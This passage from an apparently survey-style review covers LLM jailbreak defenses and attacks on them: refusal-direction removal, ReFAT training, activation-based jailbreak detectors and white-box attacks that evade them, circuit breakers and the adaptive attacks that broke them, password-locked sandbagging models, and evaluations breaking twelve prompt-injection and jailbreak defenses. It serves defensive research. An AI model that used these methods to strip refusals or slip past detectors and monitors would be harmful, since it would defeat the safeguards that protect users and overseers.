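The original direction also mixes different reasons for refusing. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including refusals of harmful requests, requests beyond the model's abilities and requests too vague to answer. The angles between these directions were typically about 53 to 66 degrees (cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6), and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular.

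Yet adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, and the choice of direction mainly affected how it phrased its refusals. To find out why, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Many features were active across several kinds of refusal and formed a shared core, while others were specific to one kind.

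Removing the direction for safety refusals left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for vague or impossible requests, so a single direction does not account for all refusals. This finding does little to reduce concern about misuse, because refusals of harmful requests still collapsed.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues had warned that their direction might represent something other than refusal, such as harm or danger. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent harmfulness and refusal at different places in the input. In Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, they compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the chat template that follows it.

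The informative cases were the models' mistakes, meaning harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. For each, Zhao and colleagues computed

s(z) = cos(z, μ₁) − cos(z, μ₂)

where μ₁ is the average for harmful requests the model refused and μ₂ the average for harmless requests it accepted. A positive score means the activations are closer to the first group. At the end of the request, accepted harmful requests scored as harmful. At the end of the template, the same requests scored like accepted ones. The earlier position therefore mostly reflects harmfulness, and the later one mostly reflects the decision to refuse.

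A second experiment tested the directions' causal effects by following a harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm. Pushing the model's activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change its answer from no to yes, while pushing them along the refusal direction left the answer at no. This suggests that the two directions represent different things.

This separation matters for defense because some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact. A detector that reads the harmfulness signal can catch a harmful request that the model is about to answer. Zhao and colleagues built one, Latent Guard, and report that it matched or beat Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to classify unsafe text. They also report that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its harmfulness signal. The detector could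 therefore help a company that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model, but it wouldn't stop someone who runs the model on their own machine without it.

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, used the same distinction to diagnose failures in 18 languages, sorted into four tiers from most to least training data. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse translated harmful requests about 8% of the time in the top tier and over 70% in the bottom two. Those rates count every non-refusal, so they overstate how often the answers were harmful. In the third tier, a simple classifier could still detect harmfulness from the activations, but the signal wasn't aligned closely enough with the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. In some fourth-tier languages, the harmfulness signal itself was weaker. Developers probably need to connect the existing signal to refusal to fix the first failure, but teach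 the model to represent the harm before they can fix the second.

### Training with the direction suppressed

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks in general work by suppressing the refusal direction (*Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, September 2024). They ran four attacks on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B: optimized suffixes, rewriting by a second model, an evolutionary search over wordings, and hand-written jailbreaks. When they succeeded, all four attacks shifted the model's activations away from the average for harmful requests and toward the average for harmless ones.

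They then restored the component along the direction to its average for undisguised harmful requests, which would be 7.2 in the example above, and almost all the attacks stopped working. Yu and colleagues interpret this to mean that jailbreaks make a request look less harmful to the model. Zhao and colleagues dispute that interpretation because suppressing refusal did not change the harmfulness signal in their experiments.

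If jailbreaks suppress a known direction, a trainer can imitate them without searching for attacks. Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) removes the direction during some training passes and trains the model to refuse anyway:

L = −q E_D[ log p_θ(r | x, v removed) ] − (1 − q) E_D[ log p_θ(r | x) ] − E_Dᵤ[ log p_θ(a | u) ]

As before, x is a harmful request, r a refusal, and u an ordinary request with a good answer a. The new symbol q is the probability of removing the direction in a given pass. When the direction is removed, the model has to learn to refuse based on other differences between harmful and harmless requests. Because training changes the direction, the method recomputes it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.

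ReFAT therefore takes little compute. Each training step needs about 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, compared with 11 of each for continuous or latent adversarial training, and 2,566 forward and 6 backward passes for R2D2. Yu and colleagues report that ReFAT takes 1,700 times less compute than R2D2, but the passes they list imply a factor of about 1,000.

The table gives their attack success rates, averaged over three automated judges, and the share of safe but dangerous-sounding requests that each model answered.

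| Model and training | Suffix attack | Rewriting by a second model | Direction removed | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 97.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, continuous | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, latent | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 97.6% |
| Mistral 7B, original | 63.5% | 69.7% | 85.6% | 92.4% |
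| Mistral 7B, R2D2 | 22.7% | 39.5% | 44.6% | 80.0% |
| Mistral 7B, continuous | 19.9% | 45.7% | 67.2% | 83.6% |
| Mistral 7B, ReFAT | 16.6% | 21.8% | 21.1% | 88.4% |
| Gemma 7B, original | 61.4% | 38.4% | 92.8% | 89.2% |
| Gemma 7B, continuous | 14.9% | 14.8% | 64.4% | 87.9% |
| Gemma 7B, ReFAT | 11.6% | 8.8% | 18.8% | 88.7% |

ReFAT outperformed the other kinds of adversarial training most clearly against removal of the refusal direction, which still succeeded 36.5% to 67.2% of the time after those other kinds of training. It also did better against rewriting attacks on all three models. It was no better than the other methods against suffix attacks on Llama 3, and slightly better on the other two models. ReFAT reduced helpfulness only slightly, but Yu and colleagues included 150 examples from the helpfulness test's dataset in the training data, so its helpfulness scores may be inflated.

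The evidence that ReFAT models resist removal of the refusal direction is narrow, because the test repeats the intervention used in training. It doesn't show how the models would behave if someone suppressed the other directions that Wollschläger and colleagues later found. Yu and colleagues also describe the refusal direction as close to the worst possible change to the activations, but they compared it only with 99 random directions for each request, and random directions rarely have much effect. A comparison with changes found by gradient search would have been a harder test.

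Some suffixes still broke the hardened Llama 3, often by making it answer in another language or in slang. Yu and colleagues blamed this on computing the direction from harmless requests that were mostly in standard English. Their explanation fits what Ifebi and colleagues found two years later.

### Detecting jailbreaks from activations

A detector can check a model's activations while the model runs, without changing its weights. One such detector, JBShield, scores how closely an input's activations resemble those of harmful requests and how closely they resemble those of known jailbreaks. It flags the input only if both scores exceed their thresholds. Its developers reported that suffix attacks on Llama 3 8B had a 0% success rate, even when they modified the attack to target the two scores.

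In *Revisiting JBShield* (May 2026), Derya and Sunar tested JBShield again, this time against an attacker with white-box access to both the model and the detector. The attacker searches for suffixes that weaken refusal and lower the harm score at the same time. The best version of the attack succeeded 53.4% of the time, and 64.1% after they recalibrated JBShield with a different number of examples. When they switched on the JBShield component that adjusts the model's activations to restore a refusal, the main attack still succeeded 30.7% of the time.

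The weakness was that both scores had to be high. In every configuration, the jailbreak score stayed above its threshold for all the suffixes, but the attacker only needed to lower the other score.

The 53.4% success rate covers only the 88 requests for which the search produced a suffix, so the attack worked on about 47 of the original 100. An attack that lowered the harm score without also targeting refusal succeeded on 50% of 94 requests, also 47. Knowing the refusal direction therefore added little to the success of this attack.

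The direction was central to the repair, however. Derya and Sunar's replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification, measures how closely the activations align with the refusal direction at three layers and at the last five tokens. This gives a list f of 15 numbers. The detector compares the list with those of harmless requests and of undisguised harmful requests, using the Mahalanobis distance

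d = √( (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) )

where μ is a group's average list and Σ its covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies within the group and which ones vary together. A difference of 0.2 counts for much more where ordinary requests vary by 0.05 than where they vary by 0.3. If an input is too far from both groups, the detector flags it. Undisguised harmful requests pass, because the model can be left to refuse them. The detector needs no examples of jailbreaks for calibration.

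With a threshold that wrongly flags about 5% of ordinary inputs, the new detector caught all 164 suffixes that Derya and Sunar had produced against JBShield. They then attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took an average of 515 search steps, 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield. They suppressed refusal for 95% of requests, but doing so pushes the 15 numbers away from the values that harmless requests produce, which makes the detector harder to evade.

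The average 13-fold increase in attack effort includes failed searches that ran to the limit of 600 steps. Successful attacks took 181 steps on average, less than five times as many as before, and an attacker who allowed more steps might succeed more often. Derya and Sunar did not test attackers who change embeddings directly, a method that other researchers had used to bypass similar detectors. They also built the detector they attacked, and they tested only one model.

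In ordinary use, a service with a million requests a day would also wrongly flag about 50,000 of them at the 5% setting. At the 1% setting, the detector caught 81% of the suffixes that had beaten JBShield. It caught only 58% of jailbreaks in which a second model had rewritten the request, compared with 77% for JBShield, because fluent rewrites produce activations close to those of harmless requests. Derya and Sunar suggest combining the detector with a check on the meaning of the text.

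### An entry on both sides

Arditi and colleagues estimated that someone with the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model could use their method to disable its refusals for less than $5 of computing. Unlike fine-tuning, the method requires neither gradients nor examples of harmful answers. They concluded that the method "marginally lowers the bar" but does not substantially change the risk of releasing weights, because fine-tuning could already remove refusals.

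That argument is fairly strong. One person who disables a model's refusals can share the modified copy, and everyone else can use it without knowing the method. An easier method adds little risk if someone would have made the copy anyway, but it adds more if it leads people to release modified copies sooner or to modify models that nobody would otherwise have touched.

But the same argument weakens one of the claimed benefits. Arditi and colleagues say their work helps build agreement that current safeguards cannot prevent misuse of open models, and that this should inform policy and release decisions. If fine-tuning had already shown that refusals were easy to remove, policymakers learned little from the refusal direction. A defender could reasonably reply that a $5 demonstration persuades people more than a technical result about fine-tuning, but then the lower cost matters to attackers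 too.

Wollschläger and colleagues argue that their work mostly helps defenders because it requires white-box access to open models and so doesn't directly compromise deployed systems. This is true for closed models that companies host, but people also deploy open models, and attackers have white-box access to those.

ReFAT is the clearest defensive product of the discovery, and its developers at Meta had it ready about three months after the finding appeared. Its benefit is smaller than it looks in the table. On Llama 3, it cut the success rate of removing the direction from 53.3% to 10.4%, but that mostly repairs a vulnerability that the finding had publicized. If the repair counts as a gain for defenders, the attack should also count as a loss. The resistance to ordinary jailbreaks is a real gain, although other training methods that don't use the direction also provided part of it. In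 the same tests, rewriting attacks succeeded less often against ReFAT than against the best of those methods, by about 5 percentage points on Llama 3, 6 on Gemma and 18 on Mistral, and ReFAT used a fraction of the compute.

Timing favors attackers because removing the refusal direction works on models that are already public, while ReFAT protects only models trained with it. Anyone with the weights can still fine-tune those models. Researchers are working on training that lasts longer once attackers have the weights, and *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) cites removal of the refusal direction as one of the threats.

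The company that hosts a closed model can compute the refusal direction, train the model to resist its suppression, and monitor activations, while a user who can only send text can't project the direction out. An attacker could still use an open surrogate model to search for suffixes that suppress the direction, but Arditi and colleagues considered it unclear whether such suffixes would transfer to closed models.

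The case for a net gain is therefore strongest for hosted closed models, provided their developers use these methods. For open models, the finding probably did a little harm, because people could already remove refusals. It is a gain overall only if it helps prevent more misuse of hosted models than it adds on downloadable ones.

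## Circuit breakers, which disrupt harmful internal states

Adversarial training and ReFAT are designed to make a model refuse more reliably. In June 2024 Zou and colleagues proposed circuit breaking, a defense meant to work even when the model fails to refuse. While a model writes a harmful answer, its activations represent the harmful content. Circuit breaking retrains the model to change those activations so that it can't continue the answer. The model may start to comply, but its output then turns into meaningless text.

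The case for circuit breakers is that jailbreaks vary much more than the harmful answers they are meant to produce. If a harmful answer involves the same activations whichever attack produced it, a defender needs examples of harmful answers but not of attacks. Zou and colleagues therefore call the method attack-agnostic. Zhao and colleagues later found that some jailbreaks leave the harmfulness signal largely intact, which gives this idea some support, although they measured the signal in the request rather than the answer. An attack that produced the same answer through unfamiliar activations could still get past circuit breakers.

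### Two datasets and two copies of the model

Zou and colleagues tried several versions of the method and preferred one they call representation rerouting ("representation" here means activations). It uses two datasets. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and harmful answers, which an "uncensored" language model wrote. They removed examples that closely resembled the behaviors in HarmBench, to keep the test separate from the training data. The retain set contains text whose activations should stay the same, including ordinary conversations and safe requests that sound dangerous. For Llama 3, they added refusals to the retain set.

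Llama 3 already refuses most harmful requests, so a request in the training text could trigger the activations of a refusal instead of those of a harmful answer. Zou and colleagues therefore included harmful answers without the request.

Training compares two copies of the model. One copy is frozen and serves as a record of the original activations. The other has LoRA adapters, small matrices added to the existing weights, and training changes only those. At each step, both copies process the same text, and the method compares their activations at layers 10 and 20. Write z(x) for the frozen copy's activations and z′(x) for the trained copy's. For harmful text x_s, the rerouting loss is

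L_s = max(0, cos(z(x_s), z′(x_s)))

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Minimizing L_s turns the trained copy's activations away from the original ones until the two are at right angles. The cut-off at zero stops the training there. For retained text x_r, the retain loss is the distance between the two copies:

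L_r = ‖z(x_r) − z′(x_r)‖₂

The total loss at step t of T is

L = α(1 − t/2T) L_s + α(t/2T) L_r

where α is a constant, set to 10 for Llama 3 and 5 for Mistral. On Llama 3, the rerouting loss starts with a weight of 10 and the retain loss with almost none. Halfway through the weights are 7.5 and 2.5, and at the end both are 5. Training therefore disrupts the harmful activations first and puts more and more effort into preserving everything else.

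In an invented two-dimensional example from halfway through training, a harmful text gives the vector (3, 4) in the frozen copy and (4, 3) in the trained one. Both vectors have length 5, so their cosine is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 25 = 0.96. An ordinary text gives (1, 2) in the frozen copy and (1.3, 2.4) in the trained one, a distance of 0.5. The total loss is 7.5 × 0.96 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 8.45, mostly from the harmful text.

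If training turns the harmful vector to (4, −3), the cosine is 0 and the loss falls to 1.25. Turning it further, to (−3, −4), would give a cosine of −1, but the cut-off counts this as 0, so the loss would stay at 1.25. By the last step, the ordinary text's distance of 0.5 would add 2.5 to the loss instead of 1.25, so reducing that distance would lower the loss more.

The vector (8, −6) would also have a rerouting loss of 0, because the cosine does not depend on length. Zou and colleagues found that the activations often grew much longer once rerouting took effect, although the loss does not reward greater length. They also tried pushing the harmful activations toward a fixed random vector, as an earlier method for removing hazardous knowledge had done. On Llama 3, this training failed to converge. On Mistral, it gave a lower average attack success rate than rerouting (2.8% against 7.0%) but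 lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.5 to 7.1.

Training with rerouting took 150 steps of 16 examples each, or 20 minutes on one A100. R2D2 took nearly 400 times as much chip time because it had to search for attacks, which rerouting does not do. Rerouting also adds no computation when the finished model runs.

### Results on Llama 3 and Mistral

Zou and colleagues tested the models on HarmBench requests with nine attacks and without any attack. The table gives the attack success rates. Cygnet is a version of Llama 3 8B that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling activations.

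| Attack | Llama 3 8B, original | Llama 3 8B, rerouted | Cygnet | Mistral 7B, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful request) | 12.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 8.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.8% |
| Automated search over fluent wordings | 3.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten requests developed on another model | 17.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 17.5% |
| Rewriting by a second model | 18.7% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 23.3% |
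| Optimized suffix | 44.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 11.2% |
| Translation into other languages | 19.3% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 7.3% |
| Control over the start of the answer | 84.9% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| Direct changes to word vectors | 80.4% | 9.6% | 7.9% | 15.7% |
| Direct changes to activations | 91.2% | 8.7% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Average | 38.1% | 3.8% | 0.8% | 9.8% |

On Mistral, the average fell from 76.7% to 9.8%. R2D2, the comparison model, averaged 31.7%, although it did better than rerouting against suffixes and translations. Rerouting hardly changed the MT-Bench scores, which fell from 8.05 to 8.00 on Llama 3 and from 7.60 to 7.53 on Mistral.

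Three attacks account for two thirds of the original Llama 3 model's average, and many attackers can't carry them out. Changing word vectors or activations requires the weights, and only some services let a user set the start of the model's answer. Over the other seven rows, in which the attacker only submits text, circuit breakers reduce the average from 17.8% to 2.4%. This is still a large improvement, but from a much lower starting point.

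Rerouting also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On 500 non-toxic requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, Llama 3's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% and Mistral's from 2.0% to 3.4%. For the rerouted models, Zou and colleagues also checked for incoherent text when counting refusals, since a tripped circuit breaker often produces gibberish. Both models still refused far fewer of these requests than R2D2, which refused 10.6%, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which refused 20.6%.

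Circuit breakers also worked on a model that accepts images as well as text. Zou and colleagues attacked the model with 133 harmful requests, each paired with an image optimized to make it comply. It complied with 14.3% of them, compared with 91.0% without circuit breakers. A written safety instruction gave no protection, as the model complied with 96.2% of the requests when given one instead.

In another test, researchers gave Llama 3 access to software functions, such as sending messages, and made 100 requests for harmful actions. Even when the test forced the model to begin with a function call, rerouting cut compliance from 82% to 14%. The model's score on a standard test of function calling rose slightly, from 74.8 to 76.0.

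### What the robustness depends on

The refusals in the retain set made Llama 3 less robust. Averaged over six of the conditions, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time with them and 0.6% without them. A likely reason is that the refusal examples contain harmful requests, and preserving the activations for those requests works against disrupting harmful activations elsewhere. Zou and colleagues kept the refusals because leaving them out also reduced the model's general ability. The harmful answers with the request removed made the model more robust. Without them, the average success rate was 5.8%.

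The kinds of harm covered in the circuit breaker set also mattered. Zou and colleagues divided the training data into six categories of harm, trained a separate Llama 3 on each and tested every model on all six. Each model resisted best in the category it had trained on. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, carried over to other categories better than training on cybercrime did. A defender who uses circuit breakers may not need to anticipate every attack but still has to anticipate the kinds of harm, because the model could remain poorly protected against any kind left out of training.

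Changing the activations may not be necessary. Using the same data, Zou and colleagues trained activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to recognize harmful answers as the model wrote them. If a probe flagged any token, the system stopped the answer and substituted a refusal. They set the threshold so that the system refused about as many harmless requests as the rerouted model did.

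| Defense | Llama 3 8B, average attack success | Mistral 7B, average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond refusal training | 32.6% | 80.6% |
| Linear probe | 9.0% | 19.0% |
| Probe with two hidden layers | 6.8% | 14.3% |
| Rerouting | 3.1% | 11.2% |

These averages cover five of the conditions. The larger probe performed almost as well as rerouting, and did slightly better on Mistral against hand-written jailbreaks and changes to word vectors. But the attackers in this test didn't know about the probes or try to evade them, so the results give little evidence of how the probes would fare against someone who did. Zou and colleagues suggest using both defenses together.

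### The first re-evaluation

In July 2024, a month after the method appeared, Schwinn and Geisler challenged its results in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. They doubted the low success rates for attacks that change word vectors directly, because in other fields an attacker who can change a model's inputs without limit almost always succeeds. Xhonneux and colleagues, including Schwinn, had already found this for language models.

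Schwinn and Geisler improved the optimization and starting point of the attack on word vectors, without further tuning. The attack's success rate rose from 15.7% to 57.2% on the rerouted Mistral and from 9.6% to 51.7% on the rerouted Llama 3. They then judged 20 answers per request, taken at different stages of the attack, and counted the attack as successful if any was harmful. This raised both rates to 100%. They checked 20 answers from each model by hand and found only one that the automated judge had wrongly counted as harmful.

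An attacker needs the weights to do this. As in continuous adversarial training, the altered vectors usually don't match any token, so an attacker who found them using a downloaded copy of the model still couldn't submit them to a service that accepts only text.

Schwinn and Geisler call their threat model unrealistically strong for proprietary models, so the 100% figure doesn't estimate how often attackers would succeed against a rerouted model behind a service. Their attack also succeeded 100% of the time on three models without circuit breakers, including Llama 2 7B Chat, so its success rate can't be used to compare defenses.

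It does count against a broader claim by Zou and colleagues, that circuit breakers remove a model's ability to produce harmful output, because a strong enough attack recovered that ability. The re-evaluation also showed that the original 9.6% was due more to a poorly tuned attack than to a strong defense. The other results in the table, including those for text attacks, should therefore be treated with caution until someone tries stronger versions of those attacks too.

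People who hold the weights can carry out the attack, but they often don't need to, because anyone can still download the original Llama 3, which has no circuit breakers. Circuit breakers could matter in an open release only if the developer never published a version without them.

Schwinn and Geisler say the release of code and trained models made their test much easier. Open release therefore helped outsiders correct the claim within weeks, which benefits defenders even though it made this defense look worse.

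### Later tests

*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* also mentions ongoing tests by others in which hand-written jailbreaks got through, but it gives no success rate. In October 2024, *AmpleGCG-Plus* reported a text-only test with results more favorable to the defense. The researchers used a model trained to generate adversarial suffixes to attack a Llama 2 7B Chat that they had rerouted with Zou and colleagues' published code. With 200 suffixes per request, the attack succeeded on none of the 100 requests in their main test set and on 10 of the 520 in AdvBench, about 2%.

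The suffix generator was trained against the ordinary Llama 2 rather than the rerouted one, so the experiment tested transfer, not an adaptive attack. The researchers suggest that the successful suffixes produced internal states unlike those in the circuit breaker set, a kind of failure that the attack-agnostic argument does not rule out. A year later, Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% success rate against circuit breakers with a reinforcement learning attack.

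In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (August 2026) examined what happens to an ability when rerouting blocks it. They used password-locked models, which researchers train to answer questions correctly only when the prompt contains a password. They then added circuit breakers for prompts without the password and tried to recover the correct answers.

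Their main recovery method finds a direction v̂ that separates activations with the password from activations without it, and replaces the activations h with

h − (h · v̂) v̂ + t* v̂

where t* is the value along v̂ when the model answers honestly. Removing a refusal direction is the special case t* = 0. On a model with only the password lock, this recovered 99% of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy. With circuit breakers added, the result was −11%, slightly worse than doing nothing. Fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%, and more elaborate fixed changes to the activations no more than 2%.

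Yet with the password, the model's accuracy was still within 0.04 of its original level, and removing the adapters brought back the ordinary password lock. Le and colleagues describe the ability as "gated, not destroyed". They think the attempts at recovery failed because the adapters act again every time the model processes a token, disrupting any correction made earlier in the network.

The evidence that rerouting doesn't erase abilities is weaker than it seems. The set-up was meant to keep the password working, so complete erasure was always unlikely. Removing the adapters returns the model to the weights it had before rerouting, so the ability would return whatever the adapters had done. Schwinn and Geisler's attack is better evidence because it recovered harmful answers with the circuit breakers still in place.

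The failure of fine-tuning is more surprising, since fine-tuning easily removes ordinary refusals. If this result holds up, rerouting could offer some protection for a model whose developer merged the adapters into the weights before release. But Le and colleagues studied hidden answers to multiple-choice questions, not refusals, and an attacker might use more data or train longer.

They also repeated the experiment on a circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. When they scored only the chosen answer, the method seemed to recover 89% of the gap. But the model's text was mostly incoherent, and coherent recovery was only 35%. Scoring a single answer letter can therefore miss the effect of circuit breakers, which is to spoil longer answers.

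### Circuit breakers in products

Gray Swan, an AI security company where Zou and several of his co-authors worked, turned the method into a product almost at once. Its *Systems online* (2024) announced in July that anyone could try the company's Cygnet model free on the web or pay to use it through an API. The announcement doesn't mention circuit breakers, but Zou and colleagues had described Cygnet as including them.

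Cygnet had the best results in tests run by people with a commercial interest in it, with an average attack success rate of 0.8% and an MT-Bench score of 8.21, higher than the original Llama 3's. Because Cygnet combines circuit breakers with other methods, these results don't show how much the circuit breakers contributed. Schwinn and Geisler did not retest Cygnet, only the two models that used rerouting alone.

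By June 2026, the web page for Cygnet presented a different product, Cygnal. Gray Swan's *Runtime Defense That Evolves as Fast as the Threats* describes Cygnal as a defense for AI agents while they run. Gray Swan says it protects any AI model by filtering the model's inputs and outputs and monitoring its use. Such a filter suits customers who rent a closed model, because they can't retrain its weights to add circuit breakers.

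xAI, the developer of the Grok models, also considered the method. In a draft risk management framework from February 2025, xAI (2025) listed circuit breakers among the safeguards it "may potentially utilize", and cited Zou and colleagues. The draft concerned future models and did not say that any version of Grok already used them. In the August version, xAI (2025) listed safety training, system prompts, and input and output filters, but no longer circuit breakers. The list that xAI (2026) put into effect in June 2026 has the same three kinds of safeguard. xAI may still use the method without listing it, but its published plans give no evidence that circuit breakers reached Grok.

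## Whether the defenses withstand attackers who adapt

A claim that a defense works can refer to any of three standards. The known-attack standard requires the defense to stop attacks already published. The adaptive standard requires it to stop an attacker who knows how it works and designs an attack for it. The effort standard requires it to make attacks hard enough to deter many people, even if a skilled team can still get through. Most of the low attack success rates that inventors reported for adversarial training, ReFAT and circuit breakers are evidence only about the known-attack standard, because the inventors mostly ran existing attacks on their own models.

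### Why research on image classifiers came to demand adaptive attacks

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write the worst-case effect of an attack on a model f as

δ*(x) = max_(x̃∈C(x)) d(f(x), f(x̃))

where x is an input, C(x) is the set of altered inputs the attacker may use, and d is the distance between two outputs. An attack tries only some of these inputs, so the largest effect it finds is a lower bound on δ*. When an attack fails, the model may be robust or the attack may be weak, and the failure alone doesn't show which. A mathematical proof could supply an upper bound, but most such proofs did not scale even to large image datasets.

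Image researchers learned that a weak attack can make a defense look stronger than it is. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and got past seven. It found that some defenses only made gradients hard for standard attacks to follow. Schwinn and colleagues count more than 50 published defenses that adaptive attacks eventually broke. Derya and Sunar, who broke JBShield, cite *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) for the method of adaptive attack.

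In February 2025, Schwinn and colleagues doubted that outsiders would do the same for language models, because the models cost too much to run, the available attacks were inefficient, and many researchers would lack the resources or the incentive. Eight months later, Nasr and colleagues reported breaking 12 defenses. Schwinn and colleagues were wrong about the outcome, but they may have been right about the resources, since Nasr's team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as university researchers.

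### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack. Gradient attacks need the model's weights. In reinforcement learning attacks, a language model writes attempts and learns from their scores. In search attacks, a language model revises the most promising attempts. The fourth kind relies on human attackers. For each defense, the team chose the attacks they thought most likely to succeed and checked the successes by hand.

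| Defense | Aimed at | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Jailbreaks | Adds optimized protective text to the prompt | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Jailbreaks | Disrupts the activations behind harmful answers | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt injection | Marks the text the model should trust | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt injection | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 95% |
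| StruQ | Prompt injection | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Prompt injection | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Prompt injection | Filters text with a classifier | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Prompt injection | Filters text with a classifier | 94% |
| Model Armor | Prompt injection | Filters text with a proprietary detector | 90% |
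| PIGuard | Prompt injection | Filters text with a classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Prompt injection | Tests whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Over 80% |
| MELON | Prompt injection | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | 95% |

The figures for the filters, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the figure for MELON is for Llama 3.3 70B. Earlier tests had found much lower attack success rates. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate on a fixed set of attacks. Zou and colleagues had measured average success rates of 3.8% and 9.8% for their two rerouted models, but the reinforcement learning attack on circuit breakers succeeded on every HarmBench request.

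The team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 prompt injection challenges, and participants beat every challenge. In the 29 scenarios shared by the competition and the search attack, the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario.

That comparison favors the people, because up to several hundred of them attempted each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The result shows that a crowd finds weaknesses that a single automated run misses, but it is weak evidence that a typical expert would outperform the search.

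### How much the result covers

Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing scores across defenses. They mostly kept each defense's original test, so the models, goals and attacks differ. Data Sentinel's figure measures how accurately the model performed the attacker's task instead of the user's, so it isn't an attack success rate in the usual sense.

Only RPO and circuit breakers target jailbreaks. The other ten defenses target prompt injection, and their failures don't establish how well filters work against jailbreaks. A prompt-injection filter looks for signs of hidden instructions meant to redirect a model, while a jailbreak filter can look for a harmful subject.

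The team also did not test R2D2, continuous or latent adversarial training, or ReFAT. They write that in image research, only adversarial training that optimizes attacks during training gave meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. R2D2, continuous training and latent training all optimize attacks this way. The best evidence against them is still the *MixAT* comparison, in which ordinary attacks broke most of the hardened models on more than half of the requests.

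Nasr and colleagues group circuit breakers with defenses trained against existing attacks, and blame the failures on poor generalization from a fixed set of attacks. This explanation doesn't fit circuit breakers well, because Zou and colleagues did not train them on attacks. The 100% result is more damaging to Zou and colleagues' claim that the method is attack-agnostic.

Some designs for AI agents fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues didn't test these designs because the attack would certainly have failed in most of the selected scenarios. Such designs suit only some tasks and don't address jailbreaks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test for system-level defenses of this general type and treats it as an open question whether they can withstand a strong adaptive attack.

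### What it costs to break a defense

Nasr and colleagues consider a defense insecure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it by running for 24 hours. This is a reasonable rule for the adaptive standard, but it doesn't settle whether a defense meets the cost standard. Their data on AgentDojo, a test in which AI agents carry out office tasks, partly settle that question for prompt injection. The medians below cover only the scenarios in which the search succeeded.

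| Defense added | Gemini 2.5 Pro, attack success | Median queries | Ordinary tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini, attack success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 14 | 75% | 47% | 73.5 |
| Model Armor | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% | 76 |
| MELON | 89% | 20 | 58% | 71% | 110 |
| PIGuard | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% | 82 |

On Gemini, PIGuard increased the number of queries an attacker needed the most, from 13 to 46, but it also nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed. Even 46 queries cost very little. Training a model to resist attacks did no better. Attacks on MetaSecAlign took a median of 37 queries, compared with 14 for the Llama model it was built from. The choice of model mattered more than any of these defenses. Attacks on GPT-5 Mini with no added defense took 58 queries and failed in a quarter of scenarios. Nasr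 and colleagues believe a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not show it.

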